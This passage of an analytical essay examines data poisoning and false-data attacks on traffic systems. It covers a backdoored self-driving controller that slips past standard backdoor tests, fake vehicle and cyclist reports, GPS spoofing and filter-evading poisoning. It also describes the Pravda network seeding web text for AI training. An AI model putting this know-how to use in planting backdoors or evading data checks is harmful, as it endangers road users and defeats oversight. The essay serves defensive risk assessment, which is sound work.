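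Those figures are probably squared distances. With three measurements, the squared distance must average 3 across the dataset, so at most 0.4 percent of examples could have an unsquared distance above 26.98, whereas the cut-off implies 1 percent. Taking square roots gives about 3.9 for the congestion trigger and 5.2 for the cut-off, so the trigger still passes.

The triggers pass the check partly because the researchers chose ones within its cut-off. The measure also covers only the traffic situation, not the car's response. A close gap behind a slower car isn't strange in heavy traffic, but speeding up behind one is. A simple rule might have found the crash examples by flagging every example in which the car accelerated towards a much slower one two metres ahead.

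Two standard tests for backdoors also failed to detect the false examples. One, spectral signatures, looks for examples that stand apart in the model's internal representations, but the false examples were mixed in with the genuine ones. The other, activation clustering, divides the internal representations into two groups and scores how cleanly they separate, on a scale from −1 to 1. Poisoned data should score clearly higher than genuine data, but the scores were 0.75 and 0.74.

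Such a small difference isn't very surprising, because the score is an average over all the examples. If the researchers calculated it for the full mixture, the 800 false examples could have changed it by only about 0.02 unless the two groups themselves changed. This score didn't reveal the backdoor, but a test for small, unusual groups might have worked better.

### From a closed ring to a real road

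The attacker in this study has three advantages that would be hard to get on a real road. The first is control of the model. The attacker obtains the genuine data, retrains the controller and gives it to the user. Limiting the false data to 1 percent therefore restricts the attacker very little, since someone who supplies the whole controller could use any amount of false data or build in the harmful behaviour another way. Such a supplier could exist, since many of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed used third-party models. But an outsider who could only slip a few records into a company's archive would have a harder task.

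Simulated drivers are another advantage. Every human driver in the simulation follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a car responds to the one ahead. At steady speed, Wang and colleagues write it as

$$v = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{T}$$

where $v$ is the speed a driver settles at, $s$ is the distance from one front bumper to the next, $s_{\min}$ is the smallest possible distance, and $T$ is the time the driver takes to adapt. With a distance of 11 metres and a minimum of 5, a driver with a $T$ of 1.5 seconds settles at 4 metres per second, while one with a $T$ of 2 seconds settles at 3. The study allows $T$ to vary between drivers, but it takes the variation from the simulator. No simulated driver looks at a phone, waves somebody in or leaves a large gap because the car ahead is behaving oddly.

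Evidence from real drivers partly supports the congestion attack. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, who asked people to drive around a circular track at the same constant speed, starting an equal distance apart. Small differences in speed grew until stop-and-go waves formed, as the attack requires. In a later experiment by Stern and colleagues, one automated car removed such waves, which suggests that a single car can affect many others, at least on a circular track.

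The same evidence suggests that a malicious driver would have trouble producing an exact speed and gap, but this may not matter much because the trigger didn't have to be exact. In a two-lane version, the trigger was centred on a speed of 4.49 metres per second for the controlled car, but it also worked at 3.80. The car barely accelerated in that case, but it was closing in so fast that failing to brake was enough to cause the crash.

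A tolerant trigger creates a different problem for the attacker, because an innocent driver could set it off. In traffic jams, cars often follow each other closely at walking or cycling speed, and the one in front often brakes. If the backdoored car crashed in ordinary queues, its maker would probably investigate long before the attacker could use the backdoor. The near-equal scores without the trigger suggest that accidental triggering was rare on the ring, but they come from a few simulated runs with one kind of driver.

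The closed track also helps the attacker. It has one vehicle for every 11 metres of road, and drivers can't leave or choose another route. A wave travels backwards through the traffic and eventually reaches the car that started it. On an open road, the same wave could die out when it reached a large enough gap. The attacker would also have to find a car with the backdoored controller, get directly in front of it and stay there at low speed without another car cutting in.

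## Would the people handling the data notice the changes?

An attacker who has enough access and knows how drivers will react can still fail if somebody notices the altered data in time. Wang and colleagues think this could happen to coarse training-time attacks because several parties often handle the data, but they cite no study for this claim. Their survey also describes small changes to recorded values as harder to detect than swapped labels, which is a reason to doubt that the people handling the data would notice them.

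### Who could notice what

Suppose a city wants a model that forecasts evening traffic. At least five parties might handle the data or the result.

| Party | What they have in front of them | What they could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment supplier | Fault reports and device logs | A detector that sticks, drops out or sends impossible values |
| Road agency | Detector readings, camera feeds and complaints | A count that doesn't match the street |
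| Data aggregator, such as a navigation company | Reports from individual phones or cars | Many phones moving as one, or a car that jumps between places |
| Model builder | The assembled training set | Outliers, gaps and sudden breaks in a pattern |
| Approving engineer | The forecast or the proposed signal timing | A result that makes no sense for that junction |

Each party could run these checks, but not every agency or company will. Each party also lacks data or knowledge that another has. The aggregator may be the only one with reports from individual phones. If four real phones on a road report 50 km/h and four false ones report 10, the agency might receive only the average, 30 km/h, which looks normal for a busy evening. The approving engineer probably knows the junction best but works with the least data.

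### How city engineers review Green Light's suggestions

Google's Green Light service suggests signal timings, which the city's traffic engineers review, approve and apply with the city's own tools, according to Google Research's *Green Light*. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reports that engineers can also adjust a suggestion before using it.

The service was well past the pilot stage by 2025. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (May 2025) reported that it operated in 18 cities on four continents, with 114 intersections in Boston alone. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* also counts more than 100 retimed or coordinated intersections, across 20 neighbourhoods.

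Green Light models traffic patterns from Google Maps driving trends, so false phone data would affect it more like a training-time attack than a live one. The false data couldn't change a light within seconds, as the false reports did in the Cologne simulation, because an engineer would first have to approve the new timing. An engineer would probably reject a plan that gave half the cycle to a quiet side street. But a plan that moved three seconds from one street to another would be hard to question, because the service is meant to suggest small adjustments like that. The reports from individual phones presumably stay with Google, so the engineer couldn't check them.

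Google says engineers can apply a change in as little as five minutes, but we can't tell from this how long they spend reviewing it. Google then measures whether drivers stop less often. This could expose a bad plan, unless the measurements come from the same phones and the attacker is still falsifying their data. A city could avoid that problem by comparing its own detector counts from before and after the change.

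### A few large changes or many small ones

Whether anyone can spot altered records depends partly on how many the attacker can reach. Suppose a detector's count for one five-minute period averages 40 vehicles, with a standard deviation of 8, so that about two-thirds of counts fall between 32 and 48. The attacker wants to raise the stored average to 42. If they alter a share $p$ of the records by $d$ vehicles each, they need

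$$p \times d = 2$$

The table shows what would happen in an archive of 1,000 counts if the model builder rejected every count above 64, which is three standard deviations above the average. It assumes that the counts follow a bell curve.

| Records altered | Change to each | Change in standard deviations | Altered records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | +40 | 5 | 49 |
| 100 (10%) | +20 | 2.5 | 31 |
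| 200 (20%) | +10 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 500 (50%) | +4 | 0.5 | 3 |

An attacker who can tamper with the detector on only one evening in twenty has to make changes that the filter will almost certainly catch, but someone with access to half of the archive can achieve the same average with changes that are each too small to notice. The claim that people will spot coarse changes is therefore reassuring mainly about attackers with little access.

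Even the coarse attack is harder to catch if the model builder doesn't know what normal data looks like. Suppose they calculate the average and standard deviation from the altered archive. In the 5 percent attack, the false counts raise the standard deviation to

$$\sqrt{8^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 40^2} \approx 11.8$$

A typical false count of 80 is now only 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the same rule catches about 31 of the 50 false records instead of 49. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that attackers can poison an anomaly detector too, if it learns from data that isn't secure.

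Checking the average works better against small changes, because the average rises by 2 however the attacker spreads them. The average of 100 counts has a standard error of $8/\sqrt{100} = 0.8$. If the model builder knows that the true average is 40, a stored average of 42 is 2.5 standard errors too high, even if no single record looks strange.

In practice, nobody knows the true average exactly. If the model builder estimates it from another 100 unaltered counts, both averages are uncertain, and the gap shrinks to about 1.8 standard errors. Last year's average may not help either, because 5 percent growth in traffic would also raise the average from 40 to 42. An agency that applied the 2.5 rule to all 400 detectors in a city would expect about five false alarms each time. If the counts all cover the same five minutes of each weekday evening, collecting 100 takes 20 weeks.

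### Checking data against the road

The simplest automatic test is a range check, which rejects values that can't occur. If at most one vehicle crosses a detector every two seconds, a single lane can't produce a five-minute count above 150. A range check would catch the absurd traffic volumes in the Anaheim routing study, but not a count changed from 40 to 42.

Comparing counts from different detectors is a stricter test. Suppose two detectors sit at either end of a 200-metre stretch of single-lane road with no side streets, and the attacker adds two vehicles to every five-minute count at the upstream end. After an hour, the counts show 24 vehicles that entered the stretch and never left. The stretch has room for about 30 vehicles at 6.56 metres each, the figure the I-SIG signal system uses for queues. After about an hour and a quarter, the counts would put more vehicles on the stretch than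 can fit.

However, a worn detector that misses one vehicle in twenty would produce the same discrepancy, so the agency would probably treat it as a fault and send a technician, who might find the attacker's device in the roadside cabinet. If the attacker had changed the readings in the archive instead, the technician would find a working detector and might close the case. An attacker who could alter both detectors could keep their counts consistent.

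For connected vehicles, engineers call this kind of test misbehaviour detection. Software compares each message with the vehicle's earlier messages, other vehicles and physical limits. It can flag a car that reports a speed of 5 metres per second but moves 15 metres in a second, or two cars that report being in the same place. These tests are less useful against false data that is consistent. The false cars that delayed traffic in the I-SIG simulations only had to appear slow or stopped, as real cars often do.

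*SECREDAS*, a research project on connected and automated driving, applied a similar check to messages going the other way, from signals to cars. In one scenario (*SECREDAS*, 2023), a hacker makes a junction broadcast a green light to every approach at once. Software detects the conflicting greens, and the roadside radio unit asks the signal to switch to flashing. The project acknowledges that a hacked signal might not respond. The check also wouldn't flag a junction that divided green time badly between approaches but broadcast its signals accurately.

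For the Cologne attack, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* suggests comparing reports from different approaches to the junction and limiting how fast a reported queue can grow, but doesn't test either idea. A growth limit would probably catch the simplest version of the attack, because ten extra vehicles in one lane within ten seconds would mean one arrival per second, about twice what a lane can carry. An attacker who knew about the limit could add the vehicles more slowly and reach the same false queue half a minute later. The tripled average wait would show up in the junction's overall figures, but the operator couldn't tell from it which reports were false.

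### Using roadside detectors to check phone data

The survey's lead author tested the comparison of independent sources in a doctoral dissertation, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023). Wang simulated decision-time attacks on a model that estimates the queue at a signal from the travel times of phones or vehicles, and calculated a second estimate from a wired loop detector and the signal's own log. An anomaly detector flagged unusual differences between the two estimates over three signal cycles. When it flagged one, the system used the loop-based estimate.

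The method detected 60 percent of the attacked cycles, and 58 percent of its alarms were correct. It cut the average error in the queue estimate from 18 to 14 percent. It was much worse at identifying individual altered vehicles. It found only 21 percent of them, and about two-thirds of the vehicles it flagged had not been altered. When Wang made the travel times noisier, the share of attacked cycles detected fell to 41 percent.

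A person would struggle to act on these alarms. If 10 of every 100 cycles in the test were under attack, the method would catch 6 of them and raise about 4.3 false alarms in the other 90. A signal with a 90-second cycle runs 960 cycles a day, so even without an attack, staff would get about 46 false alarms a day from one approach. Software can make better use of the alarms, because switching to the loop-based estimate for one cycle does little harm if the alarm was false.

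Wang also tried three methods that look for outliers within the phone data, including TRIM, the regression defence by Jagielski and colleagues. They did little against subtle attacks, and the combined method, which also uses the second source, had a lower error at every strength of attack.

All of this assumes the attacker can't tamper with the loop detectors or the signal's log. Wang considers them relatively secure because they use wires. That may be true when the attacker only has a few phones, but an intruder in a signal network like the one in Michigan might be able to alter the log too. Some agencies also use detectors that send their readings by radio instead of wires.

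Wang also tested the idea on GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals make a car miscalculate its position. In this test, the trusted source was roadside radio units 1,500 metres apart. The table compares this defence with the better of two methods that had no roadside data.

| Attack | With roadside data | Best method without it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 4-metre error | 99% of false positions caught, no delay | 86% caught, no delay |
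| Error that grows from a small start | 84% caught, first alarm after 2 s | 49% caught, first alarm after 3 s |
| Growing error, added to recorded real trips | 67% caught, first alarm after 6 s | 38% caught, first alarm after 6 s |

The growing error was harder to catch because the car compares each GPS reading with its running estimate of its position. By the time the error is large, earlier false readings have already shifted that estimate. The roadside units give the car a reference point that the attacker hasn't altered.

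### Would anyone notice the lights themselves?

An attacker who has broken into the signals doesn't have to falsify any traffic data, but drivers and engineers might notice the new timings. Thodi, Mulumba and Jabari (2020), in *Noticeability Versus Impact in Traffic Signal Tampering*, looked for changes to the lights that would do a lot of harm without standing out. They compared each attack with the best possible timing, and measured two things:

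$$\text{impact} = \|x_S^* - x_S\|_1 \qquad \text{noticeability} = \|x_{\text{conf}}^* - x_{\text{conf}}\|_0$$

Here $x_S$ is the flow of vehicles that get through the network, and $x_{\text{conf}}$ records which of the conflicting movements has a vehicle crossing in each two-second step. An asterisk marks the values under the best timing. Impact is therefore the loss of traffic getting through compared with the best timing, and noticeability is the number of steps in which the crossing movements differ from it.

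The tests used four small invented networks of single-lane, one-way streets, with 4 to 23 junctions. A few well-chosen changes could cut throughput severely. Longer attacks did more harm, and in light traffic the first few changes did more harm in the denser networks. The amount of traffic had little effect on the shape of the trade-off.

This is useful evidence about how much harm a small change can do, but "noticeability" here is only a count of changed time steps. Shortening 25 green lights by 4 seconds each changes 50 two-second steps, as does extending one red light by 100 seconds, but drivers would complain about the long red light much sooner. Thodi and colleagues didn't ask any drivers or engineers what they would notice, and their attacks lasted no more than 20 minutes.

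Thodi and colleagues replace the count of changes with a sum that is easier to calculate, but the printed formula rates tampering as less noticeable than leaving the lights alone. If a vehicle crosses in a given step under both the original timing and the attack, nothing has changed, yet the formula gives a score of 2. If the attack stops the vehicle, the score falls to 1. This may be a misprint, but unless their code differs from the formula, the trade-off curves don't measure what they are labeled as measuring.

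### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Attackers who tamper with training data can design false records to get past automatic checks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such checks, each of which discarded the most unusual 5 percent of the training data in each class. The attacker could add false records equal to 3 percent of the clean data. Adding about 124 false emails to the 4,137 used to train a spam filter raised its error rate from 3 to 24 percent. For a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the error rate rose from 12 to 29 percent.

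The attack was designed to avoid two kinds of filter. Some filters look for isolated records, for example by measuring the distance from each record to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The attacker placed false records close together so that they wouldn't be isolated, however far they were from everything else. Other filters measure each record's distance from the centre of its class. A small number of false records can hardly move that centre, so the attacker searched for the most harmful records within the allowed distance.

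Koh and colleagues also tried earlier attacks that weren't designed to get past filters, and the filters defeated all of them. This supports the claim that crude changes get caught, in this case by simple software. But one carefully planned attack got past all five filters, so they didn't work as independent checks. The standard backdoor tests also missed the false examples in the self-driving car study.

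The experiment favored the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the final test data and how the defender would train the model. When the defender trained the model differently than the attacker expected, the attacks generally still worked, but a filter that removes records the model fits badly became more of an obstacle.

Koh and colleagues also left out human reviewers, assuming there was too much data to read. A false email in their experiment was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any sentence a person would write, so a reviewer might reject it at once. A reviewer couldn't spot a false traffic count this way, because a false count of 44 looks the same as a real one.

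False data is harder to disguise in traffic counts, however. The spam filter used 5,116 features, more than it had emails, so a false email could be harmful in one feature and look ordinary in thousands of others. A traffic record with only a time, a place and a count has few other features to make a false value look ordinary. Poisoning a simple traffic archive may therefore be harder than the attack on film reviews and spam suggests, though a model trained on camera images would have at least as many features as the spam filter.

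### What nobody can prove from the data alone

Better filters can't completely solve the problem. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove that no test of a stored dataset is guaranteed to reveal a training-time attack if the attacker could freely alter part of the data. Their proof covers linear control systems in general, not traffic specifically, but simple counts can illustrate the idea.

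Suppose an archive shows 40 vehicles at detector A and 20 at detector B. Both counts may be genuine. But perhaps detector A really counted 60, and the attacker subtracted detector B's count from it:

$$60 - 20 = 40$$

If the attacker did this to every record, the archive would be identical to an unaltered one from a city with less traffic at A. A test that looks only at the archive therefore could not distinguish the two.

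The proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and can change the unprotected records by any amount. Shinohara and colleagues call such an attacker unrealistic. The defender doesn't know how the sensors relate to the system they measure. Learning that the attacker had altered only a few sensors wouldn't help the defender, who still couldn't tell which ones.

A traffic engineer usually knows more than this defender. If the lane at detector A can't carry 60 vehicles in that time, the engineer can rule out the second explanation. The proof therefore shows that a defender without outside knowledge can't be certain, but it doesn't show that tests fail in practice.

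Shinohara and colleagues assume that the operator keeps some of the records where the attacker can't reach them. A controller designed from these protected records alone has worst-case guarantees as good as those of any controller that also uses the unprotected ones. Once the controller is running, the operator can use clean live measurements to learn how the protected and unprotected sensors relate, and then recover the original values of nearly all of the altered records.

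This recovery is exact only if the system is linear and free of noise, and the protected sensors reveal enough about its state. Traffic is noisy and nonlinear. Suppose an agency can use live data from protected detectors to predict detector A's count with a typical error of 5 vehicles. It couldn't recognise a single count that was 4 too high. But the average error over 100 predictions would have a standard error of 0.5, so a 2-vehicle shift in the stored average would equal 4 standard errors and be easy to detect. To make this comparison, the agency would need live readings from detector A that the attacker wasn't also falsifying.

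### How more parties can mean less oversight

More people handling the data means more chances to notice a problem, provided that they check independently. Suppose each of five parties has a 30 percent chance of spotting an attack. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them spots it is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

If everyone handling the data runs the same filter, the probability of detecting the changes stays at about 30 percent. It could be lower if each party assumes that someone earlier checked the data.

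The attacker may also be able to skip some of the checks. False records that enter at the model builder's office never pass through the supplier, the agency or the aggregator. If only the model builder and the approving engineer can catch them, the probability of detection falls to $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51 percent. More parties also give an attacker more places to break in, because each has its own staff, passwords and computers. If each of the five had a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of parties alone is a poor guide to whether a dataset is safe.

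Federated learning makes oversight even harder. The phones or cars share only model updates, so nobody at the centre can run a range check on the raw counts or compare two detectors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cars train on counts that are 40 too high. In a shared archive, these would be the easiest false records to find. In federated learning, the only sign is that 50 updates differ from the rest, and 50 cars with accurate counts from an unusually busy district might produce the same pattern. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum, which hides even this difference.

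The server can still limit the size of each update. A developer could also have each car check its own data before training, but an attacker who had taken over a car could switch that check off.

### Which changes would get caught

The detection rate in the second row below comes from Wang's simulation. The rest are rough judgements that assume the party named runs the check.

| Change | Who would probably notice | How soon |
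|---|---|---|
| Impossible live readings | Software at the signal or the aggregator | Within seconds |
| Live phone data that disagrees with loop detectors | Software that compares the two | Within a few signal cycles, though it may miss about 4 in 10 attacked cycles |
| Believable live data, such as one slow car | Perhaps an engineer investigating the delay | Days or weeks, if at all |
| A few large changes to an archive | The model builder | Before training |
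| Many small changes to an archive | Someone with protected records or independent counts | Weeks or months |
| A signal plan that makes no sense | The approving engineer | Before anyone uses it |

Detection comes too late for many live attacks. An attacker who wants one quick trip across town will have finished it before an engineer reviews that day's delays. Training-time attacks give defenders more time, but someone still has to compare the archived data with another source.

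If nobody notices the changes, the finished model's errors may still reveal the attack. A forecast of 42 vehicles on a street that averages 40 will be too high week after week. With one forecast each weekday evening, collecting the 100 comparisons in the earlier example would take about five months. But the forecast will look accurate if the attacker is still adding two vehicles to the detector's live counts.

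## What field tests and recorded incidents show

In 2020, two Dutch security researchers made traffic lights turn green for cyclists who didn't exist. Because they did this on public roads, it is the most realistic test of false traffic data described here. As in most tests outside simulation, they falsified live inputs and did not alter training data.

### Fake cyclists at real lights

Some Dutch municipalities had connected cycle lights to phone apps so a light could turn green sooner when a cyclist approached. Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn of the security company Zolder found two such systems that accepted reports of imaginary cyclists. According to Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future*, the first system cut the wait for the cycle light as far as its settings allowed, as if somebody kept pressing the button. In the second, which about ten municipalities used, the light turned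 green at once if the junction was empty and sooner than usual if it wasn't.

The roads, lights and controllers were real. Neelen and van Duijn had to study how the apps reported cyclists, but they didn't need to know the control logic or have access to a signal cabinet.

They didn't measure any harm, though. The abstract of their conference talk, *Hacking Traffic Lights*, warns that an attacker could influence traffic "at scale", since the method worked from any location. But DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) reports Neelen as saying they hadn't tried to disrupt traffic. The effect at one junction might be modest. Suppose a green light for cyclists takes 12 seconds, including the change of lights, and cyclists normally request it in one of every three 90-second signal cycles. If an attacker requested it in every cycle, it would take up another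 8 seconds per cycle on average, or about 9 percent of the junction's time.

The safety system still prevented conflicting greens. The apps went offline for improvements after the researchers reported the problem.

### Real radios, simulated traffic

*On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack tested at Mcity, a closed test site at the University of Michigan. The test used three real roadside radios: one to broadcast messages from simulated cars, one to receive messages for the signal system, and one for the attacker. The traffic and the signal controller were virtual, and the controller ran I-SIG, the connected-vehicle system from the earlier simulations.

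The attacker added one false car per signal cycle. In one version, the car appeared to slow down so much that it would need 64 seconds to reach the junction, enough time for two maximum greens of 30 seconds and the 4 seconds between them. In the other, it appeared to have stopped at the back of a 15-vehicle queue.

| Share of vehicles connected | False report | Increase in average delay |
|---|---|---|
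| 100% | Late arrival | 23.0% |
| 50% | Late arrival | 17.6% |
| 50% | Queue | 8.7% |

The false queue did less harm because it could extend only the first of the two greens.

The largest increase is close to the 19 percent that Huang and colleagues found for one late car in pure simulation. The two results aren't independent, because the same six people wrote both papers and used the same limits on green times. The new test shows that false messages can travel through real radios in time to affect the signal plan, but it adds no evidence about how real drivers or a real controller would respond.

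Feng and colleagues call the attack black-box, but they assume that the attacker already knows I-SIG's two weaknesses and when it makes its plans.

### Real controller software in the laboratory

In *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, Gao and Liu (2026) ran the original software of three controllers in a test environment. Two of the controllers had controlled real signals, one in Helsinki and the other in Orlando, but Gao and Liu didn't attack either site. They found 17 security problems. Anyone who could reach the network could trigger four of them, and someone who could only send detector messages could trigger another four.

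These are software flaws rather than poisoning, but they weaken the earlier claim that false data can only produce lights that the settings allow. In one test of the Helsinki software, detector requests turned two movements green at the same time, although the settings required a one-second gap between them. The program looked up the gap in the wrong direction, so it treated some pairs of movements as needing no gap. An attacker might therefore use false detector data to cause an unsafe command without breaking into the controller. The tests didn't include the malfunction unit, which should stop such a command from reaching the lamps.

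### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

The best measurement of the gap between laboratory and product results comes from attacks on traffic signs, in which the attacker puts stickers on a sign so that a trained model no longer recognises it. These attacks alter the model's live inputs, not its training data.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on four recent car models to find out how common this is. On the roof of a parking structure, they drove the cars at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

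The researchers didn't know how the cars' models worked, so they planned each attack on two public surrogate models. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others only one, which gave five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations in total. They tried each combination three times. Twenty-eight never worked, and the other two, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time.

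The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers when the attacks faced unfamiliar models.

| Attack | Published success against unfamiliar models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published result did worst, even though its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code wasn't public. Poor copies probably don't explain the failures, since the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original papers' tests. But each combination was tried only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three attempts in one case out of eight.

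Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had seen for one second, even after it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work every time the car might detect the sign. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the attack works 90 percent of the time at each, independently. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

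$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

By contrast, an attack with a fake sign succeeds if the car recognises the sign even once. If the car had only a 10 percent chance of recognising it at each moment, the attack would succeed 88 percent of the time.

However, memory can't fully explain the results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled had it.

The drop from 51.6 to 6.67 percent shouldn't be assumed for all attacks on traffic data. A signal system that averages its readings or compares sources might weaken an attack in a similar way, but the Dutch cycle lights had no such protection and responded to a single false report.

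### What counts as a poisoning incident?

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, knew of no poisoning incidents reported in the media or earlier research. They rank the evidence for an attack on four levels: a test of the algorithm on an unrelated task, a test on a relevant driving task, a test on a vehicle or similar equipment, and a reported vulnerability in a car on the road. Five of the six poisoning attacks in their table reached only the second level. The sixth, a backdoor that made a model detect lanes wrongly, reached the third because researchers had tried it on a small testbed vehicle. It is the only training-time attack among the hardware tests described here.

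Their statement covers autonomous vehicles up to 2024, so it doesn't rule out later incidents or incidents involving traffic signals. In 2022, Feng and colleagues knew of no attacks on connected-vehicle signals, and they attributed this largely to the systems still being in development.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) features four prominent cases of poisoning, none of which involves traffic. Two of the four, the altered warfarin data and the work on Wikipedia and image datasets, are research demonstrations that didn't corrupt a system people were using. The list is selective, so it could omit a less prominent traffic case.

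In their survey of traffic research, Wang and colleagues write that several sources confirm poisoning attacks in practice, but many of their examples are researchers' demonstrations, such as misleading a vehicle with false satellite signals. The cases of the Dutch cyclists and the cart of 99 phones on Google Maps were also demonstrations. They involved real instances of false live data, but the people behind them wanted to expose a weakness or make a point.

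Other attacks on traffic systems can look like poisoning in a news report:

| Event | What the attacker changes | Is it poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at a road agency | Access to files and computers | No, unless the attacker also alters traffic data |
| Break-in at a signal controller | Settings or commands | No |
| Prank message on a road sign | What drivers read | No, because no model or controller receives false data |
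| Fake vehicles or cyclists | Live inputs | Yes, at decision time |
| False records in an archive used for training | Training data | Yes, at training time |

Even the survey doesn't keep these apart. It includes attacks on road signs and on fixed-time signals, which don't use live data.

### A poisoning campaign in another field

Hershkovitz traces the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of outlets, from 2014 to 2025. The network places manipulated material on the open web and in several language editions of Wikipedia, where AI developers may later collect it as training data. AI systems that search for information may also repeat it directly. The network seeks political influence, and the access it needs is easy to get because anyone can publish a web page.

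The network doesn't need to know which model will use its material. It also doesn't need any particular page to end up in the training data, since it can publish many more. But the evidence of an effect is weak in this case, because putting false material where a developer might collect it doesn't prove that a model learned from it.

The closest equivalent in traffic would be a long campaign of false reports sent from phones. This would take more effort than writing web pages and would affect only the roads where the phones appeared to be.

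### Why silence proves little

Public reports would be scarce even if some attacks had taken place. Somebody has to notice the false data and recognise it as deliberate, but a worn detector can produce the same errors. An agency that finds corrupted counts might delete them and take no further action.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that European rules on automated vehicles include monitoring and reporting on safety in service. Because the rules apply to vehicles, they could easily fail to cover a city's corrupted traffic forecast. Even after a crash, investigators may need the manufacturer's help to read the vehicle's data and may have little training in automated systems. They could establish that a car failed to brake without examining its training data.

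There are also few learned signal controllers to attack. Raphael Stern, a researcher quoted in the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* (June 2026), considers it only a matter of time before such controllers run real signals. His team simulated four Minnesota junctions with real traffic patterns, and false vehicle counts quickly made the learned controller perform worse. Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof" by comparison, but they are protected only against false live data.

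A rough calculation shows how little the silence tells us. Suppose 100 traffic systems could be poisoned, and each has a 1 percent chance of an attack each year. Over five years, we would expect five attacks. If operators recognised one attack in ten and made half of those public, the expected number of public reports would be

$$5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

If the attacks were independent, the chance of no reports in five years would be about 78 percent. These figures are invented, but there would probably be no reports with or without the attacks. The absence of reports is better evidence against large, obvious attacks, which more people would notice.

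### Why attacks may wear off

Changing traffic can weaken an attack, as Wang and colleagues warned, but how quickly this happens depends on how the system learns.

Suppose a forecast is a running average that gives each new month a weight of 20 percent and everything before it 80 percent. An attacker who has raised the forecast by 40 vehicles then stops. If traffic stays the same, the error after $k$ months is

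$$40 \times 0.8^k$$

The error falls to about 10 vehicles after six months and 3 after a year. A model trained once and never updated would keep the whole error. One retrained every year on the latest three years of data would keep some of it until the false records dropped out.

Changes in traffic can hide or expose the error. If the attacker raises a forecast from 40 vehicles to 44 and traffic then grows by 10 percent, the altered forecast turns out to be correct. If traffic falls by 10 percent, the forecast is 8 vehicles too high and somebody is more likely to notice.

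If a model treats each month separately, false counts for July might not affect its December forecasts. An engineer who checked the model in winter would find nothing wrong, and the error would return the next summer.

Live attacks don't fade like this, but they can end abruptly, as the Dutch attack did when the apps went offline. A backdoor may last longer than a general error if its trigger is rare in ordinary traffic.

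### Impact times likelihood

Feng and colleagues define risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, added up over every possible attack:

$$R = \int_{\Omega} F(B)\,p(B)\,dB$$

$B$ is one possible false vehicle path, $\Omega$ is the set of all such paths, $F(B)$ is the harm $B$ would do, and $p(B)$ is the probability of $B$. Suppose one attack would add 100 vehicle-hours of delay and has a 1 percent chance of happening this year, while another would add 5,000 and has a 0.5 percent chance. The first adds 1 vehicle-hour to the total expected delay and the second adds 25, so the less likely attack deserves more attention.

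Because nobody knows the real likelihoods, Feng and colleagues assume for defence purposes that every false path is equally likely and equally harmful. Reducing the risk then means reducing the number of paths that can get past the checks. I don't think this works well against an attacker who chooses which false path to use. A filter that blocked 90 percent of false paths would appear to remove 90 percent of the risk, but if it let through the slow car that does the most damage, the attacker would use that one.

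Wang and colleagues use a simpler scale of low, medium and high. They call their ratings tentative, and some are hard to reconcile with the evidence.

| Target | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Connected-vehicle signals | High | High |
| Traffic estimates and forecasts | High | High |
| Ramp meters (signals on motorway entrances) | High | Medium |
| Fixed-time signals | Medium | Medium |
| Electronic road signs | High | Low |

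On this scale, a high likelihood means the attacker is motivated and capable and the defences don't work. Connected-vehicle signals get that rating, although Feng and colleagues knew of no attacks on them. Both can be true if the rating describes what would happen once such signals were common, but a city without connected-vehicle signals can't use it to decide what to protect this year.

The survey's idea of likelihood also combines how often people try an attack with how often it succeeds. It would help to separate them:

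$$P(\text{successful attack}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success if attempted})$$

An attack that works 80 percent of the time but has a 0.1 percent chance of being tried in a given year has a 0.08 percent chance of succeeding that year. An attack that works only 5 percent of the time but has a 20 percent chance of being tried has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, more than twelve times as high. Simulations and field tests measure how often an attack works when tried, but the chance that it is tried depends on whether anyone would want to do it.

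### Who would choose poisoning?

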